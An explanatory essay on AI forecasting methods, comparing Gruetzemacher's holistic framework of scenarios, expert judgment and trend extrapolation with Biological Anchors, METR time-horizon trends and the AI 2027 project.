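# Should AI forecasting combine scenarios, expert judgment and trend extrapolation?

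## The 2019 proposal and the methods it joins

AI forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect society. Governments want such estimates for planning policy, and AI safety researchers want them for deciding which problems to work on first. Most forecasts have relied on a single method, such as surveying AI researchers, extrapolating a trend, or writing a scenario. In 2019 Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Auburn University in Alabama, proposed combining these methods. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* describes a repeating process that uses measured trends, expert judgment and scenarios to build one map of possible technologies, with probabilistic dates. The proposal assumes that the methods have different weaknesses, so each can compensate for the others.

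Gruetzemacher wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning any set of AI technologies that could dramatically reshape social structures or the quality of life of social groups. Human-level AI, the more familiar target for forecasts, has no definitive test, and society might change enormously without it. The engineer Eric Drexler, for instance, has described a future in which many specialised AI services together do what people usually expect of a single general AI system.

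In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four earlier definitions of "transformative" and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One requires a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution but doesn't explain what counts as comparable. Another requires "radical changes" in welfare, wealth or power. A third covers everything between a system that plays one video game and a superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed "practically irreversible change" as the common core, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity meets that standard, and so do nuclear weapons, which changed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy unaffected.

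### Three families of method

Statistical methods work from measured data. The simplest is trend extrapolation, which extends a historical series into the future. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) call chess its most noteworthy success. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess suits extrapolation unusually well because ratings measure playing ability directly, apply to old and new programs alike, and go back decades. Gruetzemacher asked for the same three properties in any good indicator of technological progress, but general intelligence has no accepted scale of that kind.

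Judgmental methods rely on people's opinions. Expert elicitation is the general name for collecting forecasts from specialists by a set procedure, the cheapest of which is a survey. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people attending three AI conferences in 2018 about five scenarios of transformative AI. They added questions to test calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. In a Delphi study, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymous questionnaires in two or more rounds. They see the group's answers between rounds and can reconsider their own without having to openly disagree with a senior colleague.

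Other judgmental methods draw on a wider public. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that would pay one dollar sells for 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%. Organisers of forecasting tournaments score participants over many questions and can identify superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. In one forecast, now mainly of historical interest, a panel of superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of advanced AI by 2060 at 50%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a write-up of the results.

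Scenario methods describe possible futures, often without assigning them probabilities. In the best-known version, which the oil company Shell popularized in the 1970s, planners write three or four storylines about how politics, markets and technology might develop, then see how a strategy fares in each. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in 2025, is a recent scenario for AI. It follows one course of events from that year's systems to the automation of AI research. In scenario mapping, a less familiar related method, users draw many possible developments as a network whose arrows show what leads to what.

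### The argument for joining them

Gruetzemacher started from the view that forecasts consisting only of dates are undesirable. A single algorithm might produce human-level AI, or engineers might assemble it from many components, and other important technologies could arrive along the way. A minister who receives only a date doesn't learn about these possibilities, which preparations to start or what to watch for in the meantime. The date also depends heavily on which milestone the forecaster has in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

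Forecasters usually prefer statistical methods where good data exist, and Gruetzemacher did not dispute this. The 2019 paper cites studies in which statistical forecasts of technology beat other kinds. But these methods are less reliable when there is little historical data, uncertainty is large and the system is complex, and all three are true of transformative AI. There is no past series of transformative AIs to extend. A forecaster can extend a proxy, such as spending on computing, but someone must then decide what the proxy implies, so the forecast still depends partly on judgment.

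Expert judgment has a poor reputation for long-range forecasting. Earlier reviewers of AI predictions found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. Gruetzemacher reads the research as showing that even superforecasters did no better than a coin toss on events more than five years away.

Ordinary scenario planning uses three or four storylines, which are too few to cover a technology that might develop along a very large number of paths, and it doesn't give them probabilities. Scenario network mapping, an existing technique, holds 30 to 50 scenarios but produces no numbers. Fuzzy cognitive maps put weights on the arrows, but they typically hold only 8 to 18 scenarios, and Gruetzemacher judged their quantitative value limited. The framework therefore centres on a new technique, judgmental distillation mapping, in which experts reduce data, forecasts and scenarios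 to one map with probabilistic dates.

This diagnosis is persuasive, but if experts are unreliable about the distant future, the proposed framework may have the same problem, because it relies on them nearly throughout. Gruetzemacher named this heavy reliance on expert opinion as one of the framework's most obvious weaknesses and also one of its greatest strengths. The framework partly addresses the problem by having experts directly forecast only the nearer technologies and calculating the dates of the later ones. But experts still have to judge what leads to what, and how strongly, which is itself a long-range judgment about technologies nobody has built.

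The argument also has a gap, because the combination may still lack what each method lacks on its own. Gruetzemacher could point to general research on forecasting, where combining forecasts from different sources of information can help when uncertainty is high. That research is a reason to try the idea, but it is not evidence about AI, and Gruetzemacher put evaluation and validation first among the work still to do.

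### Brundage's earlier framework

Gruetzemacher knew of only one previous framework for the problem, which Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, presented at a conference in early 2016. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, also disliked giving a single date for human-level AI. He pointed out that a model showing the likely order in which tasks become easy to automate would be useful to policymakers even if it contained no dates.

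Brundage wanted a causal model of progress, with computer hardware as an explicit input. Such a model would have to represent several ways that hardware and software interact. Faster chips raise the performance of an existing algorithm, and better software lets researchers spread one task over many machines. Either kind of improvement can speed up a system on the same task. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Brundage cited an earlier study by Katja Grace, which found that across several domains, better algorithms had contributed between 50% and 100% as much to progress as better hardware had.

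Human effort enters the model in two ways. The number and quality of researchers help determine how fast algorithms improve, and money or research-years could serve as a measure of this effort. People also tune individual systems by hand, so a result that needed little tuning represents more progress than the same result after months of expert adjustment. The last element is the relation between sub-fields. Good language processing in one system and good vision in another do not produce a machine that can do a job requiring both. Brundage suggested modelling the interactions between abilities as positive where one helps another and negative where combining them reduces performance.

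Brundage starts with a quantitative model and derives scenarios from it to aid policy, whereas Gruetzemacher's 2019 proposal makes scenarios and expert opinion part of the forecast itself. The two drew on overlapping research but emphasized different points. Brundage stressed findings that quantitative forecasts of technology generally beat qualitative ones, and that model-based predictions about AI beat intuitive ones. Gruetzemacher stressed how little usable history there was to put into a model. Neither paper shows which approach is better, since Brundage did not estimate the model's parameters and Gruetzemacher illustrated the map with made-up inputs. Brundage's later work moved towards combining scenarios, expert judgment and formal models, which Gruetzemacher took as a sign that integration was necessary.

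### What forecasters thought in 2020

A year after the proposal, Gruetzemacher and four co-authors ran a Delphi study to find out which questions and methods specialists thought the field should pursue. They invited 32 experts, most with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, participants answered four open questions. The organisers merged the answers into lists and returned them for comment. Twelve participants then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, though many left items blank.

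| Method | Mean importance | People scoring importance | Mean feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (statistical and judgmental) | 4.52 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 6 | 4.40 |
| Delphi studies | 3.69 | 7 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 9 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 8 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 8 | 3.93 |

Hybrid methods had the highest mean importance of any method on the list. This gives the 2019 proposal some support, but only six people scored hybrid methods for importance and only six scored extrapolation. The gap of 0.45 between the two means is about one standard error, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The gap between hybrid methods and tournaments is harder to attribute to chance.

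"Hybrid" in this list also means combining statistical and judgmental methods. Scenarios, the remaining part of Gruetzemacher's framework, are listed separately and scored slightly below the 3.64 average for all methods. So the experts favoured part of the proposal. They also rated hybrid methods slightly below average for feasibility and extrapolation well above average.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the missing scores and a likely self-selection bias, with practitioners apparently over-represented among those who replied. Even a larger and more complete group would have given only opinions about which methods deserve attention. Nobody in the study made a forecast with a hybrid method and compared it with the outcome. The participants seem to have felt the lack of such tests, because they rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62.

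### RAND's 2026 review

The most recent broad review of the field comes from RAND, the non-profit research organisation where the Delphi method began. Sarma and colleagues cover surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models based on computing power, with some attention to scenarios. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, a narrower target than transformative AI.

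Two of their recommendations closely resemble Gruetzemacher's. They want funders to support a wider range of methods and to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers on complex systems. They also want to combine forecasts with scenario planning, so that a forecast shows how the outlook changes under different decisions. They note that an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell much about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

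Gruetzemacher wanted to combine many inputs in one map with probabilistic dates and then plan from the map, whereas Sarma and colleagues would replace the question of when AGI will arrive with "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" They advise decision-makers against simply averaging the available forecasts and suggest examining the competing views of technological change behind them. They consider structured disagreement more useful than consensus. One can accept all of this and still doubt that merging the methods into a single forecast is wise.

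Estimates from surveys, markets and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method. But combining forecasts cancels errors only to the extent that the errors differ, and the researchers warn that forecasting communities and AI companies can make the same errors because they share social networks and incentives.

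The review's human researchers disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the researchers gave direction, checked facts and citations, and revised. They found and corrected invented references and overstated claims, and they describe the document as a synthesis of public literature, not a systematic review or original empirical research. The review's support for diverse methods is therefore the considered advice of people who know the field, and it includes no new test of whether combined forecasts are more accurate.

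## How the framework produces a forecast

Gruetzemacher's framework centres on judgmental distillation mapping, a form of scenario mapping. There is no strict limit on how many possible developments a scenario map can include.

### From roadmaps to scenario maps

In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) argued for scenario mapping by pointing to a failed attempt to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI (HLAI). In 2009, thirteen specialists met to choose a series of milestones between the AI of the day and HLAI. They agreed on very little, because they tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research. The workshop produced seven milestones on a grid, such as reading comprehension and learning to play video games, but no agreed route between them. The disappointed organisers compared HLAI to a mountain with many ways up, where nobody can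 tell which is easiest until they reach the top.

A scenario map can show many of these routes at once. In scenario network mapping, about 20 people spend four half-day workshops proposing several hundred scenarios, then keep the few dozen that seem plausible and connect them. They can divide any scenario into smaller ones and add or remove scenarios as new information arrives.

A fuzzy cognitive map gives each concept a value between zero and one and connects the concepts with weighted arrows, so a user can change one value and calculate how the change affects the others. These values express how strongly something is present, but a forecaster wants to know when it will arrive. Judgmental distillation mapping keeps the weighted arrows and gives each technology a distribution of possible arrival dates.

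### Collecting and distilling the material

The forecasting team begins with measured data, people's judgments and scenarios. The framework requires only scenarios and a map of indicators, and the team can choose how to obtain them. In practice, Gruetzemacher thought a reasonable result would also need surveys, interviews and tech mining, which means searching publications and patents by computer for patterns in research. The optional methods are Delphi studies, prediction markets, superforecasters and a scenario network mapping workshop on the routes to general AI.

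The team then questions experts in repeated rounds of interviews and questionnaires. Showing everyone all the material would overload them, so the team divides it up and writes individual questions. An expert might see a chart that extends a past trend and judge whether the extension is reasonable. An expert who disagrees explains why and suggests a better trend. The interviewer can ask whether economic limits would stop the trend before it reaches the milestones on the chart, or raise another expert's objection. Most of the questions may still concern qualitative material, such as how one technology contributes to another.

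The team builds a single network from the answers. Gruetzemacher expected it to hold roughly 6 to 20 technologies, although a comparison of techniques in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* gives 6 to 30. The weights on the network's arrows show how strongly one technology contributes to another.

The team collects probability distributions for the nearer technologies from experts, markets or superforecasters. It then calculates dates for the more distant technologies, which Gruetzemacher thought those sources could not forecast.

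### Calculating the later dates

The calculation uses Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws one arrival date for every technology the team forecast directly, then follows the arrows to work out dates for the rest. After thousands of runs, a technology's estimated probability of arriving by a given year is the share of runs in which it arrived by then.

In this example with invented dates, technology A arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2034, and technology B in 2029, 2031 or 2033, with each year equally likely. Technology C needs both A and B, plus two more years of work. There are few enough possibilities to list them all instead of drawing at random. There are nine equally likely pairs of dates if A and B are independent, but only three if they always arrive early or late together.

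| Year C arrives | Probability if A and B are independent | Probability if A and B are early or late together |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 2032 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 2033 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| 2035 | 2/9 | 0 |
| 2036 | 3/9 | 1/3 |

C's median date is 2035 if A and B are independent and 2033 if they move together. Moving together also raises the chance that C arrives by 2033 from 44% to 67%, even though the separate forecasts for A and B don't change. Real technologies often move together, since a chip shortage or a fall in funding would delay many of them at once.

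The links between technologies affect the forecast even more. If C needs only one of A and B, and the two are independent, its median date falls to 2031. Two experts who agree on every date they forecast directly could therefore be four years apart on C, if one thinks A and B are alternative routes to it and the other thinks both are necessary.

Experts supply the links in Gruetzemacher's method. The 2019 paper does not discuss correlations between the input technologies, so a team would have to ask the experts about those too. A program that draws each date separately treats the inputs as independent, which is a strong assumption.

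The whole map could also be wrong. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, which describes a related project that feeds expert judgments into a risk model, treats the model's structure as a separate source of uncertainty. It also suggests lowering confidence in the model's conclusions to reflect doubts about long-term forecasting. A team using distillation mapping could account for structural uncertainty by running the simulation on several rival maps. Otherwise the resulting distribution will probably be too narrow.

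### Planning and the next round

One of the finished map's two uses is planning. The map concentrates on technology, so planners add political, social and economic conditions using scenario methods that don't require AI experts. They might write three or four storylines for politicians and the public, and keep a more detailed scenario network internal because it may contain sensitive information. They can also act out scenarios in a role-playing game to train the players and refine the scenarios.

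The team also uses the map in the next round of forecasting. It combines what it learned from the experts with updated indicators, chooses new things to forecast and repeats the process. Gruetzemacher suggested holding a round perhaps once a year, for instance at a workshop attached to an annual conference, and offering participants a gift card or help with lodging.

A drawback of this order is that political events can also change the dates. A war that cut off the supply of chips would delay many technologies on the map, but planners consider such events only after the team has calculated the dates. Gruetzemacher mentioned a possible extension in which experts forecast economic and political events while the technology map stays fixed. Technology would still influence politics in the forecast, but not the reverse, at least until the next round.

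### The 2018 survey

Gruetzemacher tried several parts of the framework separately. For the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and one on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses.

Respondents estimated when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people currently do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. The questions avoided terms such as "human-level AI". In some scenarios many specialised systems could divide the tasks, while in others one broadly capable system had to do them all. The table gives respondents' median estimates of the number of years from 2018 until each scenario would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened.

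| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Specialised systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Specialised systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have moved on to other questions. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes a newer survey in which nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers and superforecasters answered questions about AI's effects on the American economy.

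One of the survey's four calibration questions asked for the probability that level-four self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019. Another asked the same about level-five cars, which can drive themselves anywhere, by the end of 2021. A third concerned the quality of the milestones reached by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The fourth asked participants in Stockholm whether an OpenAI system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and participants in Prague whether deepfakes would affect the coming American elections.

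Some of these outcomes were still unknown when the researchers wrote their paper, so as a shortcut they assumed that anyone who gave a probability of 0% or 100% was a poor forecaster, unless the person had inside information. Of the 157 respondents they counted as experts, 41 had given such a probability at least once. The researchers added this measure to their statistical model and called the results inconclusive. So the survey didn't establish whose forecasts a team building a map should weight more heavily.

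Respondents also saw a chart showing the computation used to train leading AI systems doubling every 3.5 months. Their combined answers gave the trend a better than 75% chance of lasting another ten years, which would multiply the computation by about 20 billion. Critics had already objected that the cost would rise much faster than chip prices fell. Distillation mapping relies on experts to correct doubtful extrapolations, but as a group these experts accepted this one.

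### The dissertation and the role-playing games

Gruetzemacher's 2020 doctoral dissertation, according to its abstract, developed and demonstrated two new scenario mapping techniques and produced forecasts with two of the methods it tried. The new techniques are probably the two that the 2019 paper had announced, distillation mapping and a workshop for mapping the routes to general AI. The dissertation also used interviews, an analysis of publications and the Delphi study, in which Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for research priorities, not dates.

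According to the abstract, this is the first known demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any context. It is evidence that a researcher can carry out the steps, but little evidence that the framework's forecasts are accurate, because the dissertation appeared in July 2020, about a year after the framework, and forecasts of transformative AI take much longer to check.

Gruetzemacher also helped develop the role-playing part. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox describe a game they had tried at more than 30 events. Players act as governments, companies and other organisations, and a facilitator decides what their actions lead to. A later version added a technology tree, in which players must develop earlier technologies before later ones.

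The designers cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. This supports using games to anticipate decisions, but not to predict when a technology will arrive. The designers also deliberately sped up the game's timeline, partly to make play more engaging.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races between companies, espionage and the theft of AI models were common in the games. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. These patterns can suggest scenarios to planners, but they are weak evidence about the real world. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, ruled on what happened in it and then reported the patterns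 themselves, with written records for only 17 of the games. They describe the game as primarily a teaching tool.

### Costs and weak points

The method is expensive because it needs many AI experts, as well as forecasters with the time to prepare individual questions and combine the answers. *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mentions travel to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for Gruetzemacher's doctoral research alone. Gruetzemacher argued that AI companies could use their own staff and well-funded non-profits could pay experts for their time. Experienced forecasters could advise while junior colleagues did most of the work.

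A panel of language models could be much cheaper to question than a panel of researchers. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used language models to run a Delphi study on the future of generative AI, and reports that this helps with the fatigue human respondents suffer. But models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement would add less information than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

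The choice of experts can greatly change the forecast. In the 2018 survey, people at the human-level AI conference expected less than half the wait that other respondents did until one broad system could do 99% of tasks, after adjustment for occupation, region and gender. They were also more certain. The 2019 paper allows a team to deliberately over-represent people from particular organisations because those closest to advanced AI may be the best qualified to forecast it. These people may also be the most committed to a particular route, and such commitments prevented agreement in 2009. A map can include rival routes, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

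The facilitator chooses which evidence each expert sees, writes the questions and combines conflicting answers into one map. Gruetzemacher acknowledged that this leaves significant room for the facilitator's judgment, so two teams could start with the same experts and data and still produce different maps. Running two teams in parallel would show how much the maps differ, but it would double the cost.

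The map published in 2019 can't be used to settle any of these doubts, because Gruetzemacher filled in the inputs at random, only to show what the output could look like. The map leads from nearer technologies, through improved language understanding and adaptive learning, to general intelligence, and it comes with charts of simulated dates.

### Plans for validation and later use

Gruetzemacher responded to such doubts by proposing a small pilot. It would include targets one to three years away, so that evidence about its accuracy would build up over three years. Good early results would justify spending more. Researchers could also test the method in other fields or test its parts separately. If the forecasts were no more accurate than those from existing methods, Gruetzemacher would also consider how much the process had helped planning, and might modify the framework.

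Short-range targets are a sensible start, but many of them would test only the technologies that existing methods can already forecast. The method's new step is calculating later dates from the links. A pilot could test that step by including some later technologies that could plausibly arrive within three years, then comparing the calculated probabilities with people's direct forecasts of the same technologies. It would also help to decide in advance what result would count as a failure, since people can call almost any planning exercise useful afterward.

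There is no known later validation of distillation mapping, and no known use of it by another group. Several projects use related ideas. *Artificial Canaries* (2021) proposes having experts draw causal graphs to find early warning signs of transformative AI. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk Request for Participation* mentions Gruetzemacher's work but uses morphological analysis, a technique that lists the possible conditions along each dimension of a problem and checks which fit together. Its 43 conditions along 13 dimensions yield millions of possible scenarios, which participants help rank by plausibility and effect on security. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, combined morphological analysis with group work modelled on the Delphi method, and describes the resulting AI scenarios as "not predictive".

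## Forecasting from computing power and trends

A compute model needs far fewer inputs than distillation mapping, which requires many expert opinions about how technologies depend on one another. The model predicts that an AI capability will arrive when enough computing power for it becomes affordable, assuming that a large enough training run will produce the capability.

### Biological Anchors

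The best-known compute model is Biological Anchors, a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra multiplied three quantities that grow over time. They are the money a developer will spend on one training run, the computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a given amount of computation achieves compared with 2020 methods. Forecasters call the product effective compute. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

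spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ computation required.

If effective compute must reach G times today's level and grows by a factor of g each year, it will get there in log G ÷ log g years. For example, a hypothetical millionfold increase would take about ten years at fourfold yearly growth and six years at tenfold. Raising the requirement another thousandfold would add about five years at fourfold growth and three at tenfold. Mistaking tenfold growth for fourfold would therefore shift the forecast by about four years, roughly as much as a thousandfold error in the requirement.

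Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology and gave each one a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
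| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation performed by all nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these was right. The human-lifetime comparison starts from roughly 10^24 operations and the evolution comparison from roughly 10^41. At fourfold yearly growth, computing power would take about 28 years to rise from the first figure to the second.

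No measurement shows that evolution deserves a weight of 10% rather than 30%. Cotra also had to judge how fast each of the three quantities would grow and when spending would reach its limit. The model is quantitative, but it relies on one researcher's judgment where Gruetzemacher would have consulted many experts.

The growth rates in Biological Anchors don't depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published an extension in 2023 in which they do. As effective compute rises in his model, AI systems take over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. This speeds up the research, which raises effective compute faster and lets AI take over still more tasks. Davidson's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

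This loop could stall if researchers have plenty of AI labour but too few computers for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at one company without running into that limit. This counts against the strongest versions of the objection, though Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow the loop later.

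### The record of Biological Anchors

In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, and attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversations, and less to events in the world.

Nobody can check the 2050 median directly yet, so retrospectives have compared the report's inputs and assumptions with later developments. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an audio version of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, credits Cotra with getting the scaling hypothesis right. The hypothesis is that networks keep gaining abilities as developers train larger ones with more computation. Alexander traces the report's main error to algorithmic efficiency.

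Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the halving took about eight months for language models. Over ten years, a halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed 16-fold, while a halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold.

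Readers disagreed about whether the error was an honest one. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed a respectable-sounding answer in advance, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have been offset by a change elsewhere in the model. Alexander replied that Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available. Cotra had rounded its figure down, but rounding up would still have given a date that was much too late. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020, a reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date. That left room for bias but isn't evidence that bias occurred.

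The argument was possible because Cotra had published the inputs. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to examine every influential compute model in this way, by challenging its assumptions, varying its inputs and comparing its predictions with outcomes.

### Extrapolating capability directly

Computing power is only an input to AI, and a forecaster would rather extrapolate a measure of what AI can do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, doubted that anyone could find such a measure. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he argued that experts would fiercely dispute any vertical axis for a chart of AI's "impressiveness". He preferred to track underlying causes, as someone heating water can watch the thermometer long before any bubbles appear.

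METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since proposed an axis. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records which tasks an AI system completes. It then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

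where t is the human time for a task and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They report that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Growing from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings, or about 22 months at the new rate and more than three and a half years at the old one.

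The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

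However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fitting a straight line to the whole history means treating these two steps as equal.

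METR has also had trouble making tests that are hard enough. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes that task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems solve too much of it for the results to separate them. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better.

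Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning for work lasting many weeks. Nobody can usefully divide the debugging of one fault, but a year-long software project may consist of many shorter tasks that a manager can hand out. If AI agents can divide projects this way, a system with a two-week horizon might complete projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people working on a large project benefit from understanding all of it.

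Tasks that require judgment are even harder to score. For its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that AI systems had also improved on hard-to-score tasks.

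The gap between test tasks and ordinary work could be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by about 18 months at METR's current doubling time. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

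### The case for trends alone

The best argument for relying on trends is their record in other technologies. Carie Mullins's 2012 retrospective study checked old technology forecasts against what happened. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis came true significantly more often than those from other methods, including expert judgment. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, fitting each to the earlier data and using it to predict the later data. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A simple exponential decline over time did almost as well.

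Mullins's result directly supports trends over judgment. Nagy and colleagues compared formulas only with one another, so their study shows that simple extrapolation can be accurate but not that it beats experts. Both studies also lean towards fields where a consistent data series already measures what the forecaster wants to know, as chess ratings do.

Gruetzemacher's framework is meant for cases where the measured trend differs from the outcome being forecast. METR's trend could continue exactly without showing whether AI can choose a good research question or run a company. A team using distillation mapping would ask experts what the trend leaves out, and its map could include paths to transformative AI that don't involve software engineering.

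These additions make the forecast harder to check. Anyone who thinks Cotra got the halving time wrong can change one number and recalculate the date, but a reader of a distillation map can't easily tell which expert's opinion changed the result. The framework also needs more people, while one researcher can maintain a compute model.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the small organisation behind *AI 2027*, combines trend extrapolation, expert judgment and scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes another member, Eli Lifland, as a superforecaster ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative. Before writing the single detailed scenario in *AI 2027*, the team extrapolated trends in computing power and AI abilities, ran about 25 tabletop role-playing exercises, and collected comments from more than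 100 people.

Two Monte Carlo simulation models supported the story's dates. Both forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system better than the best human programmers at the coding involved in AI research. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to the length the authors thought such a system would need. The other started with the date when AI would master an existing set of research-engineering tests, then added the authors' estimates of the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tests and real work.

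The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, although most of the authors had a single most likely year close to 2027. A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time tends to run fast, because a step can finish very late but only a little early.

#### Criticism and revision

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied and adapted the models before publication. They expected a longer wait because of bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives and government intervention. According to FutureSearch, the *AI 2027* team gradually moved towards this view during 2025, then returned to earlier dates at the start of 2026.

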